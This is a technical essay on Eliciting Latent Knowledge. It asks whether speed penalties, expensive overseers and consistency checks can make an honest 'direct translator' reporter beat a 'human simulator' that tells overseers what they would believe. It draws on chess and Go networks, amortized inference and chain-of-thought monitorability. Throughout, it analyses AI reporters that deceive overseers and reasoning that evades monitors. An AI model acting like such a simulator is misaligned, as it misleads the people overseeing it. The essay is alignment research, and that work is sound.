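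To see how large the overseer can be, suppose that training the predictor takes as much compute as running it a trillion times, and that labeling may add 10 percent to that. With a billion labels, the overseer can use as much compute on each question as 100 runs of the predictor. With 10,000 labels, it can use as much as ten million runs.

It may be hard to keep the number of labels that low. In their discussion of labeling errors, Christiano and colleagues write that the reporter might need a lot of data, because ELK is hardest when the honest reporter is complicated compared with the predictor. The designers could train on a billion cheap labels and add 10,000 expensive ones. But then only one question in 100,000 is hard, and by the arithmetic above, λ has to be below about 0.00001 or the model does better by guessing. Giving the expensive questions more weight would help, but only until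 the reporter starts to memorize the 10,000 answers.

The ratio also measures only what the overseer spends, not what it costs a reporter to predict her answer.

### Fifty experts out of a hundred

Several people in the prize discussion tried to make simulation less attractive by other means. One proposal, described in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, was to train an extra part of the model to simulate humans, by penalizing it for telling the truth whenever there was a lie the humans would have believed. The real reporter would then be penalized for using about as much compute as this simulator. The proposal didn't win a prize. Its obvious weakness is that a different simulator could escape the penalty by taking a little more or less time.

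Another participant wanted to start with an evaluator who is easy to fool, punish the reporter for exploiting her, and repeat this with slightly better evaluators up to evaluator 100, who is as good as a human. The participant hoped the reporter would learn never to deceive anyone. The replies pointed out that a reporter that imitates evaluator 100 from the start would get a perfect score. Even one that began by imitating evaluator 1 might learn after a few rounds that the evaluators keep improving, and jump ahead to imitating evaluator 5 or 10.

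The participant then suggested hiding the target by picking 50 of 100 types of expertise at random for each training question and rewarding the reporter for matching that committee. About 10²⁹ committees are possible, far too many to simulate. The participant admitted that this was not foolproof in the worst case, but hoped somebody could prove that a model would be exponentially unlikely to learn to simulate the full panel.

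The number of committees matters much less than it seems to. Suppose each committee takes a majority vote, and each expert would give the same answer whoever else was on it. A reporter can ignore the membership and estimate how many of the 100 experts would say yes. The standard formula for drawing without replacement gives the chance that a random committee of 50 has a majority for yes:

| Experts who would say yes | Committees with a majority for yes |
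|---|---|
| 55 of 100 | 79% |
| 60 of 100 | 97% |
| 70 of 100 | 99.999% |

A single estimate predicts the decisions of nearly all the committees unless the experts are almost evenly split. Pollsters rely on the same fact to forecast an election without interviewing every voter.

Real experts talk to each other, and a single specialist in transistors might convince the other 49, so the reporter needs to estimate how many of the hundred could spot the trick. If five could, 97 percent of the possible committees include at least one of them. If only one could, only half the committees will find the trick, and the reporter has to know who was chosen. Random committees do make simulation harder on questions like that. But the reporter then has to predict what one specialist will notice, and the number of other possible committees, about 10²⁹, doesn't make that prediction harder.

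### Checking one story against another

A human simulator considers each scene separately and gives the answer a person would find most convincing. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose comparing a reporter's answers across scenes. If two scenes have almost the same actions and footage, and the reporter discloses tampering only in the one where a person could see it, the overseers have reason to be suspicious.

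A more detailed example uses a statistical trace. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, which it does 1 percent of the time. In another 1 percent of cases, the vault's actions tamper with the camera so that everything looks fine. Some actions have an innocent-looking feature X, such as repeatedly reading the same place in memory, which can corrupt the memory next to it. X leads to tampering 49 percent of the time. The predictor has learned this, but people think X is irrelevant and still put the chance of tampering at 1 percent.

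When X occurs, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The human simulator has to explain all those reassuring pictures with the human model, in which a safe diamond and a hacked camera are equally likely explanations. So it gives each of them half the credit:

| When X occurs | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
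| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together, although nothing in the vault prevents that. This pattern arises because the simulator reasons backward from the footage and stops searching once it finds one explanation. Overseers could penalize the pattern even if they never find out what X does.

Checks like this could make simulation computationally demanding, because a reporter has to account for scenes other than the one in front of it to pass them. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question using a manageable amount of memory. Two provers who can't communicate must each answer without knowing what the other has been asked,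 so they need a story that holds up under every combination of questions. In general, they can't find a false one even with exponential time. The verifier can therefore check a much larger class of claims with two provers than with one.

A reporter is in a similar position when it answers questions about many scenes without knowing which ones the overseers will compare. But the theorem relies on questions that mathematicians designed to expose any false story. Nobody has designed such questions for diamonds and cameras, so the overseers have to rely on their sense of which patterns look odd.

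Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false but consistent story always exists. Otherwise, the checks alone would establish the truth, but people usually also need a preference for simple explanations. They suggest that a reporter might find such a story by starting with the human simulator's answers, looking for pairs of events that will appear suspiciously related, and adjusting the answers to remove the pattern without changing the predicted footage.

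Finding out which way to adjust them takes the most computation. The direction depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe when X occurs, and the straightforward way to learn this is to run the predictor on many scenes. That could easily take more computation than translating.

The counterexample reduces the compute needed by using an intermediate model that is better than the human's but much smaller than the predictor. Suppose the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N, and the predictor 10¹² × N. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take 2,000N. Even a translator that reads only one in a million of the predictor's nodes has to read 1,000,000N, which is 500 times as much.

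A commenter in the prize discussion objected that a model of size 2N would lack most of the predictor's knowledge. It might account for the memory trick, but its corrections would be wrong on a more exotic attack, and the reporter would fail the checks. The commenter concluded that the right balance of penalties should favor the direct translator. The reply was that the reporter only has to do almost as well on the checks as the direct translator, because its speed makes up for the difference.

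The commenter then asked why doubling the size of the human model should fix most of its disagreements with a model a trillion times larger. The reply was that the most suspicious patterns should come from the biggest disagreements between human and predictor, and that a slightly better model would probably notice those too. Neither side had a measurement. The exchange also raised a problem with the consistency checks. People are wrong about some patterns, so the truth will sometimes look inconsistent to them, and a strong enough penalty would favor a reporter that tells them what they expect. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check would give direct translation a large computational advantage.

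## Can a model predict an expensive overseer without running its reasoning?

A speed penalty favors the direct translator when the translator can look up an answer that a human simulator has to work out. But a simulator may be able to avoid that work too. An explicit simulator runs the overseer's reasoning step by step, so it needs more computation when she thinks for longer. An amortized simulator predicts her verdict using shortcuts learned in training, so its computation doesn't grow with the length of her reasoning. The expensive-overseer defense fails if training can find an amortized simulator that is both accurate and fast.

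### Paying in advance

Gershman and Goodman call an inference algorithm memoryless if it starts from scratch on every question, so answering the same question twice takes twice the computation. An amortized algorithm stores some of its results and reuses them to answer later questions.

The military hierarchy from their experiments shows how this works. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if her superior has defected and 0.3 if the superior is loyal, and the general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Suppose both lieutenants under a captain have defected. By Bayes' rule, the captain has defected with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. The lieutenants provide evidence about the general only through what they reveal about the captain, so anyone who has the 84 percent can calculate the probability that the general has defected without considering the lieutenants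 again.

People seem to reuse answers in this way, and not only to save time. Among 146 participants, those who answered the simpler question first tended to carry their answer over to the complicated one, including its errors. The correlation was only 0.28, so many other things influenced their answers. Participants who saw the questions in the opposite order showed no such link.

The most thorough way to amortize is to store every answer. Programmers have done this for chess endings with seven pieces or fewer, so a program that reaches one can look up the result. But such a table needs a row for every possible case, which is about a million rows for 20 yes-or-no features and about 10³⁰ for 100. A neural network has far fewer parameters than that, so it has to learn regularities that cover many cases. The reasoning is done in advance, when the examples are labeled and the parameters are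 trained, rather than each time the network answers.

Let T be the cost of reasoning out one answer, t the cost of a learned answer, n the number of labeled examples, C the cost of training, and N the number of answers somebody will eventually want. Amortizing saves computation if

N × T > n × T + C + N × t

Ruoss and colleagues used 15.3 billion Stockfish evaluations to train their chess network. Even if training and running the network took no computation, it would save computation overall only after replacing another 15.3 billion evaluations. This trade-off doesn't apply to a reporter under a speed penalty, because the penalty counts only t.

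Memory is limited too. Gershman and Goodman suggest that it makes more sense to store common inferences than rare ones, and that a complicated inference isn't worth storing if simpler stored ones can produce it. A model with too few parameters will therefore tend to do worst on rare questions that don't break down into familiar parts.

The accuracy that a model loses by not reasoning afresh is the amortization gap:

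gap = average loss of the learned answers − average loss of freshly reasoned answers

If the task is to predict the overseer, running her reasoning reproduces her verdicts exactly, so the second term is zero and the gap is the share of her verdicts that the model gets wrong. The model may make these errors because it has too few parameters, too few examples, or too few steps to compute the answer.

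### Functions with no known shortcut

Cryptographers build functions that resist this kind of learning. A hash function turns any text into a short string of bits, and changing one letter of the text changes about half of the bits. If you feed the output back in a million times, nobody knows how to find the last string without computing all the earlier ones in order. A thousand computers are no faster than one, because each step needs the output of the one before. Solved examples don't help, since the result for one starting text is no use in predicting the result for another.

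A time-lock puzzle has the same property, but with a secret way out. Pick two prime numbers and multiply them to get N. Start with 2 and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by N. With the primes 7 and 11, N is 77, and ten squarings give

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

Someone who knows the primes can skip the squarings. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, which is 1,024. Dividing that exponent by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and only this remainder affects the answer. So the answer is 2⁴, or 16.

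In this tiny version, a learner could also notice that the sequence repeats every four steps. With primes hundreds of digits long, the sequence takes so long to repeat that no learner would ever see the cycle. How long it takes to predict the result depends on what the predictor already has. The person who made the puzzle can do it instantly, while everyone else needs t steps.

Researchers believe that hashing and squaring have no shortcut because many attempts to find one have failed. The time hierarchy theorem proves that some functions have no shortcut, though these functions are less natural. Suppose f(n) is a running time that a machine can calculate, and g(n) × log g(n) grows more slowly than f(n). Then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in about f(n) steps on inputs of length n, but no program can solve it in g(n) steps. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not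 in n².

The proof builds such a problem by contradiction. Let D be a program that takes the text of another program, runs that program on its own text for up to f(n) steps, and gives the opposite answer. Suppose a much faster program F always agreed with D. D can be given the text of F, padded with enough blank lines that D has time to finish running F. D then gives the opposite of F's answer on that text, so F doesn't always agree with D.

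This is weaker support for the expensive-overseer defense than it may seem. F must disagree with D somewhere, but it could still be right almost everywhere, and a reporter only has to be right almost everywhere on the training questions. The theorem also concerns a single program that handles inputs of every length, whereas a trained model only has to handle inputs up to some size and can store results computed beforehand in its parameters.

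A separate argument does allow for work done beforehand. There are so many yes-or-no functions of n bits, and so few small circuits, that nearly all the functions need about 2ⁿ/n logic gates. For 100 bits, that is about 10²⁸ gates, which is hardly better than a table. But an overseer's verdict is not a typical function. She reaches it in a feasible amount of time, so a circuit not much larger than her own computation can reproduce it. The argument doesn't show whether a much smaller circuit would do.

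### Running cost is an upper bound

Running the overseer is one way to predict her, so prediction never has to cost more than running. If R is the cost of running her and P(ε) is the lowest cost of predicting her correctly on all but a share ε of the questions, then

P(ε) ≤ P(0) ≤ R

Nothing in this puts a floor under P(ε). Checks that almost never change her mind raise R and leave P(ε) where it was.

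A yes-or-no verdict can still be hard to predict. For example, you can only guess whether the millionth hash in a chain ends in 0 or 1 unless you run the chain. Many verdicts about the world are easier to predict because similar situations usually have similar explanations, and causes leave more than one trace. An insurance investigator may spend three weeks on a warehouse fire, interviewing the staff and sending samples to a laboratory. A colleague who has read five hundred of her files might guess "arson" from the owner's debts and the missing stock, and usually be right.

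In a made-up example, an overseer starts with a first impression and then takes k reasoning steps, each of which reverses her current opinion with a small probability p. A model that uses little compute learns to predict only the first impression. The final verdict matches that impression with probability (1 + (1 − 2p)ᵏ) / 2.

| Reasoning steps | Each step reverses her opinion 1 time in 1,000 | Each step reverses it 1 time in 100 |
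|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 91% |
| 100 | 91% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 50% |

Two overseers that each take 100 steps need the same amount of compute to run, but the low-compute model predicts one correctly 91 percent of the time and the other little more than half the time. The table also understates how much amortization can help, because its figures are based on the assumption that nothing in the question indicates which steps will reverse the overseer's opinion. A model that learned, for example, that forged invoices usually overturn a first impression of "accident" would do better.

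### Go and chess without search

Board games are the best place to measure the amortization gap, because researchers can run the same program with and without its search. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go in a loop that resembles iterated amplification. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A tree search ran the network 1,600 times per move in the first training run and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game, which made the next searches stronger.

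Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, after 29 million games of self-play, the full program had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The network alone, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. On this scale, a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means the network would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

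The network compares much better with older programs. AlphaGo Fan, which defeated the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 and used search on 176 graphics processors. Two years later, one pass through the network was nearly as strong. The network still stayed weaker than its own teacher, partly because the teacher used the network and improved whenever it did. AlphaGo Zero therefore doesn't show how closely a model could match a fixed teacher.

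AlphaGo Zero also had trouble with ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board through a long series of forced moves. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. One likely reason is that a ladder has to be followed move by move, and a single stone on the far side of the board can reverse the outcome. This makes ladders more like a chain of hashes than most of Go is.

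Chess provides a teacher that stays the same. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, they compared their own network with Stockfish, and two other programs with and without search:

| Without search → with search | Rating without | Rating with | Puzzles without | Puzzles with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network → AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network → Leela | 2,418 | 2,858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
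| Ruoss and colleagues' network → Stockfish, its teacher | 2,299 | 2,711 | 95.4% | 99.8% |

The gaps are 400 to 500 points, much smaller than in Go. With gaps of this size, the version without search would score between 6 and 9 percent against the version with it. On puzzles, all the networks except AlphaZero's lose only a few percentage points. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

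Puzzles are a better guide than games to how well a reporter could predict an overseer, because a reporter gives one verdict at a time, while small weaknesses add up over a game. A player who blunders on one move in a hundred will blunder at least once in a third of 40-move games. But the 4 percent of puzzles that the network gets wrong could be exactly the positions in which search changes the answer, and a chess master who looked at the network's games found that it made occasional tactical mistakes.

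Larger networks did better, with diminishing returns. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised the rating by 234 points, and roughly doubling the network from there added 40. Depth helped up to a point. Among small networks with the same number of parameters, those with 8 layers solved 79.5 percent of a set of puzzles, those with 16 layers solved 81.3 percent, and those with 32 layers solved 79.5 percent. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further scaling would close the remaining gap or whether that would take a new kind of network.

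The networks' performance depended heavily on the number of labels. A small network that learned Stockfish's score for every legal move solved 83.3 percent of the puzzles, while one that learned only the best move in each position solved 65.7 percent. The first did better mostly because it had about 30 times as many labels. With only 10,000 games, or about 15 million scores, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, getting better on their training positions but worse on new ones.

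The network also learned Stockfish's evaluations without learning its plans. Every forced win got the same score of 100 percent, so in a winning position the network might keep switching between winning plans and never finish the game. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network gave each of its top five moves at least a 99 percent chance of winning and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The network's grandmaster-level rating is therefore partly due to search, though only a little. The weakness matters less for a reporter, which only has to indicate whether the diamond is there.

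Removing search doesn't necessarily reduce computation. A network of 270 million parameters needs about 43 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate one move, counting two operations per parameter for each of the 79 symbols it reads. That is probably more than a single processor core performs in the 50 milliseconds that Stockfish had. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow and expect them to do poorly in tournaments that limit computing power. The network does need fewer sequential steps, because it has 16 layers and the work within each layer can happen all at once. A speed penalty that measures elapsed time would therefore favor it, but one that counts every operation might not. Removing search saves computation more clearly in AlphaGo Zero, whose search calls the same network thousands of times.

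Later networks also play well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a 15-layer Leela network that won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100 while using a single pass per move. But the top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, which aren't comparable with ratings from games against humans.

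### Unfamiliar boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how a network of the same size handles unfamiliar kinds of positions. They trained it on about 525 million positions, each labeled with Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training data every position that can only arise when a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes another piece, such as a board with three white queens, and then tested the network on those positions.

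The chess model found the whole solution to 58.8 percent of ordinary puzzles and 54.7 percent of puzzles with unfamiliar piece combinations, so it could handle a mild change. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 percent of its moves were still legal, but it picked Stockfish's best move only 2 percent of the time. Its ability to make legal moves carried over to these boards much better than its ability to choose good ones.

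The researchers also had it play full games against weakened versions of Stockfish. In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a random order. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture all of White's pieces to win.

| Game | Place among six players | Rating compared with Stockfish level 2 | Rating on Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 115 points higher | 1550 |
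| Chess960 | 5th | 124 points lower | 1571 |
| Horde | 6th | 360 points lower (than a version of Stockfish built for chess variants) | 1178 |

The network's expected score against the same level of Stockfish fell from about 66 percent in standard chess to 33 percent in Chess960. But its rating on Lichess, where it played people and other programs, hardly changed. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish plays both games the same way, by searching, while people, like the network, rely on remembered openings and patterns that work less well in Chess960.

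An overseer who works out each answer afresh would be like Stockfish, and an amortized simulator would predict her less accurately on unfamiliar questions. If she relies on habit, the simulator might do better. The simulator's failure on unfamiliar questions may not help much with ELK, because training will already have selected it by then, and imitating the overseer poorly does not make a reporter honest.

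### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

A language model's counterpart to search is its chain of thought, the text it writes before giving an answer. Suppose one model writes 5,000 words of reasoning before it answers "yes." Designers can train a second model on only the question and the final "yes," so that it has to produce the answer in a single pass through its layers.

Parameters can partly replace written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly. This matters to OpenAI for safety, because longer written reasoning gives a monitor more to read. Amortization does the reverse, using a larger model to shorten the reasoning.

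How much a model can do without writing anything down seems to depend heavily on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence of this strong correlation.

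This counts against the expensive-overseer defense, because people keep making the predictor in ELK better at prediction. If better prediction brings better unwritten reasoning, a reporter built on a stronger predictor may more easily reach the overseer's verdict in one pass. But the overseer's assistants also improve, and we can't tell from the correlation which of the two improves faster.

It also doesn't prove that models amortize their reasoning. A model could answer without writing out its reasoning because training has stored the relevant inference in its parameters, or because it carries out the steps inside its layers. Wang and colleagues found that some changes of architecture improve unwritten reasoning too. One candidate is the looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers several times. The post by draganover mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is built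 this way. Looping lets a model take more sequential steps without adding parameters, so a looped model that predicts the overseer well may be an explicit simulator that doesn't write its steps down. A speed penalty would grow with every loop, but using inferences stored in the parameters would add nothing to it.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* discusses a different saving, in training compute. Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and error, and a large run can take a great deal of compute. According to the post, training the original model to imitate the finished one recovers most or all of the new capability with a tiny fraction of that compute. The saving is less certain for pretraining. The post leaves open, for example, whether distillation could produce a base model as good as GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the training compute. It bases these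 judgments on experience and gives no measurements.

The student in this case is usually about as large as its teacher, and it imitates everything the teacher writes, including the intermediate steps. It doesn't have to discover how to solve the problems, but it may need just as much time per answer as the teacher. This kind of distillation therefore doesn't show that a model can skip the overseer's reasoning, though it suggests that a few demonstrations may be enough when the student already has most of the required abilities.

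### What makes an overseer hard to amortize

A reporter that had only 10,000 verdicts to learn from would have little chance of learning to predict an expensive overseer's judgment without running her reasoning. But if the reporter is attached to a large predictor trained on millions of inspection reports, accident inquiries and scientific disputes, the predictor may already contain most of what it takes to guess how a careful investigation will turn out, and 10,000 verdicts might be plenty to adapt that to one overseer. A shortage of labels protects best against this if her conclusions differ from anything that people or weaker overseers have concluded before.

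An overseer is also harder to compress if the answers to her earlier questions actually change what she asks next. In the five-round example, the amplified overseer's unrolled tree contains 100,000 calls to the first model. If each person in the tree asks all ten subquestions at once, the longest chain of dependent steps is only five levels deep, and a network with a few dozen layers might imitate the whole tree by working on many branches in parallel. If each subquestion instead depends on the answer to the previous one, all 100,000 calls could form a single chain, even though the total compute is the same.

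Designers could defeat the amortized simulator by making the verdict depend on a long chain of hashes. But the predictor wouldn't have computed the hashes either, so the direct translator would have nothing to report, as with the encrypted message.

They have more control over how much of her work a student sees. The Redwood post expects that models that reason in "neuralese," internal vectors that people can't read, could be much less efficient to distill from their readable inputs and outputs, because the student has more hidden state to learn. If an overseer's assistants work in private and she publishes only a yes or a no, the student gets at most one bit of information per question. If she publishes every subquestion and its answer, as the stepwise distillation in amplification does, the student also gets thousands of smaller examples with each verdict, most of them far easier to learn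 than the verdict itself.

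## Can both hopes hold at once?

Amplification needs good shortcuts to the overseer's answers. The expensive-overseer defense allows such shortcuts, but only if they take more computation than direct translation, so there may be room for both hopes. The derivation below shows how much room there is. It is original to this report, and its numbers are made up.

### Three costs

Three amounts of computation matter, each averaged over the training questions:

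- T is what the direct translator uses per answer.
- S is what the cheapest dangerous reporter uses per answer. This reporter matches the overseer on the training questions but follows her into error on others.
- B is the most computation a model may use per answer.

Christiano and colleagues suggest a natural value for B. They say a model that can answer questions about what it knows must take about as long to run as one that can't, so B is roughly the compute needed to run the predictor.

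The compute needed to run the overseer, R, is a fourth quantity, and it doesn't determine any of the other three. It only puts an upper limit on S, the compute needed to simulate her, so making her think longer doesn't necessarily make S larger.

Suppose the overseer is right about every training question. Both reporters then give her answers, so distillation can succeed if either of them fits the budget:

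T ≤ B or S ≤ B

Under a speed penalty, the defense needs the translator to be cheaper:

T < S

If the translator is cheaper and at least one reporter fits, the translator fits. Both hopes therefore hold when

T ≤ B and T < S

It doesn't matter whether S is above or below B. If simulating the overseer is too demanding, distillation produces a translator, which still gives the overseer's answer whenever she is right. This doesn't hurt amplification, because the next overseer gets an assistant that makes fewer mistakes.

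Researchers might want a copy that matches the overseer everywhere, mistakes included. They may have tested her thoroughly, for example, and want to deploy exactly what they tested. The simulator must then fit the budget too, which leaves the window

T < S ≤ B

The copy and the reporter would be separate models in this case. Training with a speed penalty would produce the translator, so the researchers would have to train the copy without the penalty. A complete copy could also need more computation than S, because the dangerous reporter that needs the least computation only has to reproduce some of her mistakes. The table doesn't include that difference.

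| Order of the costs | Can a cheap model give her correct answers? | Does a full copy of her fit? | Does a speed penalty favor the translator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T < S ≤ B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T ≤ B < S | Yes | No | Yes |
| S ≤ T ≤ B | Yes | Yes | No |
| S ≤ B < T | Yes | Yes | No |
| B is below both | No | No | Neither reporter fits |

A successful copy of the overseer shows that S is below B. This would refute the defense only if the defense needed S to be above B, as the argument that the hopes conflict assumes. But a speed penalty compares the reporters with each other, not with the budget, so it can favor the faster one even when both fit within the budget. Similarly, a commuter who can afford a taxi every day may still take the cheaper bus if it gets her to work at the same time.

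The defense may also be unnecessary. The Alignment Research Center mentions that a simulator of the strongest overseer might answer every question correctly. In that case, no dangerous reporter of this kind exists, and simulating the overseer is as good as translating.

### The price of a wrong label

If the labels are perfect, any difference between T and S is enough. Wrong labels change this, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator doesn't. Let ε be the share of training labels that are wrong in this way, and c the loss for contradicting one. The translator has the lower total loss when

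λ × (S − T) > ε × c

Suppose the penalty is 10⁻⁹ per operation, a translator needs a million operations, and one label in 10,000 is wrong, with each wrong label adding a loss of 1.

| Operations the simulator needs | Extra penalty for the simulator | Extra loss for the translator | Lower total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | Translator |
| 1,100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Tie |
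| 1,050,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | Simulator |

If the simulator needs 10 million operations, the translator wins comfortably. If amortization cuts that to 1.05 million, the simulator wins, even though it is still slower than the translator. The defense works only if the simulator needs more than T + εc/λ operations, which here means over 10 percent more than translation.

Better labels reduce that margin. With one wrong label in a million, a difference of 1,000 operations would be enough. A penalty a hundred times heavier would have the same effect, but the translator would incur a penalty of 0.1 on every answer and could score worse than a reporter that guesses, as in the earlier example.

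Mixed strategies are a bigger problem. S is the average number of operations used by the most efficient dangerous reporter, which may be a hybrid that simulates on some questions and translates on others. Suppose simulation takes 200,000 operations on half of the training questions and 19.8 million on the rest. It averages 10 million, so the translator seems more efficient. But a hybrid that simulates on the easy half and translates on the hard half averages only 600,000, if it can tell them apart with little computation. S is then 600,000, well below T. The translator needs the least computation overall only if it takes fewer operations than simulation on every group of questions that a reporter can easily recognize, not just on average.

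That is a lot to ask, but Christiano and colleagues would settle for a winning reporter that contains a translator. They find it plausible, though less likely than not, that better penalties could make the typical bad reporter use direct translation internally, along with other tricks. If people knew what the other tricks were, they could remove them and keep the translator.

### Training that doesn't charge for time

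A standard neural network does the same amount of arithmetic on every input. If one pass takes 10 million operations, it takes that many whether the network translates, simulates the overseer, or outputs "yes" every time. Ordinary training may therefore apply no speed penalty, which would make the left side of the inequality zero. A single wrong label could then be enough to make training favor the simulator.

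Christiano and colleagues note that their speed penalty only works if the reporter controls how long it runs. One way to do this would be to attach an output to every layer and penalize answers from later layers more heavily. Even without an explicit penalty, there may be some pressure against simulating the overseer if the predictor and reporter share a network, because capacity used for the simulation can't be used to improve predictions. It isn't clear how strong that pressure would be.

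The designers could instead put a hard limit on the reporter's computation. This version of the defense works only if simulating the overseer takes more computation than the limit allows. If the assistants have the same limit, and amplification has already produced one that copies the overseer within it, then the limit can't exclude the simulator and the two hopes conflict.

A tighter limit for the reporter, b, would avoid it:

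T ≤ b < S ≤ B

Suppose the translator needs one million operations and the simulator needs 10 million. A limit of three million on the reporter would then allow only translation, while the assistants could have a limit of 20 million and copy the overseer in full. However, the designers don't know T or S. They could shrink the reporter until it started to fail on the training questions, but the smallest reporter that still succeeds is whichever one needs fewer operations. If S is below T, they will have selected the simulator.

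### How expensive can translation get?

In the Game of Life example from Christiano and colleagues, an object can fill a 1,000-by-1,000 block of cells, so a translator may have to check a million cells, while a simulator starts from a single count.

Examples like this led other researchers to ask whether ELK is solvable at all. Training can only search through reporters up to some size and running time, so if there were no limit on the computation direct translation could require, no training method could be sure of finding it. Christiano replied that the translator's computation might grow without limit and still be a small fraction of the predictor's, perhaps 0.1 percent. He counts a fact as known only if the predictor uses it to predict better, so there is some hope that the translator needs no more computation than the part of the predictor that uses the fact, plus an amount that depends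 on the human's model of the world.

If he is right, the translator fits the budget, since B is about the compute the predictor uses. But the translator could still need more compute than the simulator. Suppose the predictor needs a billion operations and the simulator needs 10 million. At 0.1 percent of the predictor's compute, the translator needs only a million. If the predictor grows tenfold and the simulator stays the same, the translator needs as many operations as the simulator. If the predictor grows a thousandfold, the translator needs a hundred times as many. The defense therefore keeps working only if the compute needed for simulation grows at least as fast as the predictor's.

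Even the 0.1 percent is open to doubt. A predictor might represent where the diamond is and where the walls are, but never work out whether the diamond is inside the walls. The reporter would have to do that itself, and other questions could take far longer calculations. One suggestion is to count a fact as known only if a short, fast program can extract it from the predictor:

length of the program + log₂(running time) < L

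A program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps scores 6 + 3 = 9, so it passes if L is 10. A coded manual fails if decoding it takes too long. A rule like this limits the computation the translator needs because it excludes the hardest questions. That could be acceptable for a vault whose owner only asks a few questions about her diamond.

Translation might also stay computationally easy because the AI thinks much as people do. A model that learns from human writing may pick up human concepts. But people think in terms of rooms and robbers because they can't keep track of every air molecule, and a powerful enough predictor might do better with concepts of its own. Nobody knows whether models would reach that point before or after they become dangerous.

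Because real networks are messy, the problem might also arise only at larger sizes. Christiano and colleagues offer a caricature in which a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters keeps working for real networks with up to a trillion. Most of a real network's parameters wouldn't belong to a single unified model of the world, so they wouldn't all make translation harder.

Several proposals try to preserve an early advantage for direct translation, which may well be the easiest way to answer questions when the predictor is small and simple. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that start with such a predictor and train a series of reporters for more and more powerful ones. Training penalizes each reporter only for its differences from the last one, and a small update to a translator should incur a smaller penalty than a switch to simulation.

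The Center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of modeling the world. It might first track every cell in the Game of Life and later track whole objects as well. The old translator doesn't work on the new model, so the reporter needs either a second translator or a simulator of the overseer for that part, and the simulator may take less computation. The reporter could then answer accurately about some of what the predictor models and imitate the overseer on the rest.

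Another proposal changes the inequality itself. It charges each reporter for the logic gates it needs, which is much like charging for every operation, but gives it credit for depending on the predictor. To find the credit, you ask how small a substitute predictor could be while the reporter still answered the training questions correctly. A human simulator needs little from the predictor except its model of people, so a small substitute will do. The direct translator needs the rest as well. If D is the difference in size between the two substitutes, the condition becomes

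T < S + D

with all three measured in gates. If translation takes only 0.1 percent as many gates as the predictor, this should be easy to satisfy, even when simulation is cheaper still.

A simulator could try to earn the same credit by giving nonsense answers whenever it detects a substitute. If it checks the predictor gate by gate, it needs one gate of checking for each gate of credit, so it gains nothing. A more efficient check would reduce the translator's advantage to the size of that check. The proposal argues that such a check would be hard to build but can't rule it out. It also leaves open how to calculate the credit during training, which would require searching for the smallest substitute for each reporter.

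### How cheap can simulation get?

A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them needs a good model of people. Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor will almost inevitably reuse that model. In an example with made-up sizes, Christiano starts with a world model of a trillion bits. Specifying honest answers might take another 10,000 bits, because the reporter has to learn how human language relates to the world model. Imitating the people who produce the labels might take only another 1,000, because the world model already includes them and the reporter just has to point to them.

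Those are lengths, not running times. Simulation gets faster only if the predictor has already done the relevant reasoning for its own purposes.

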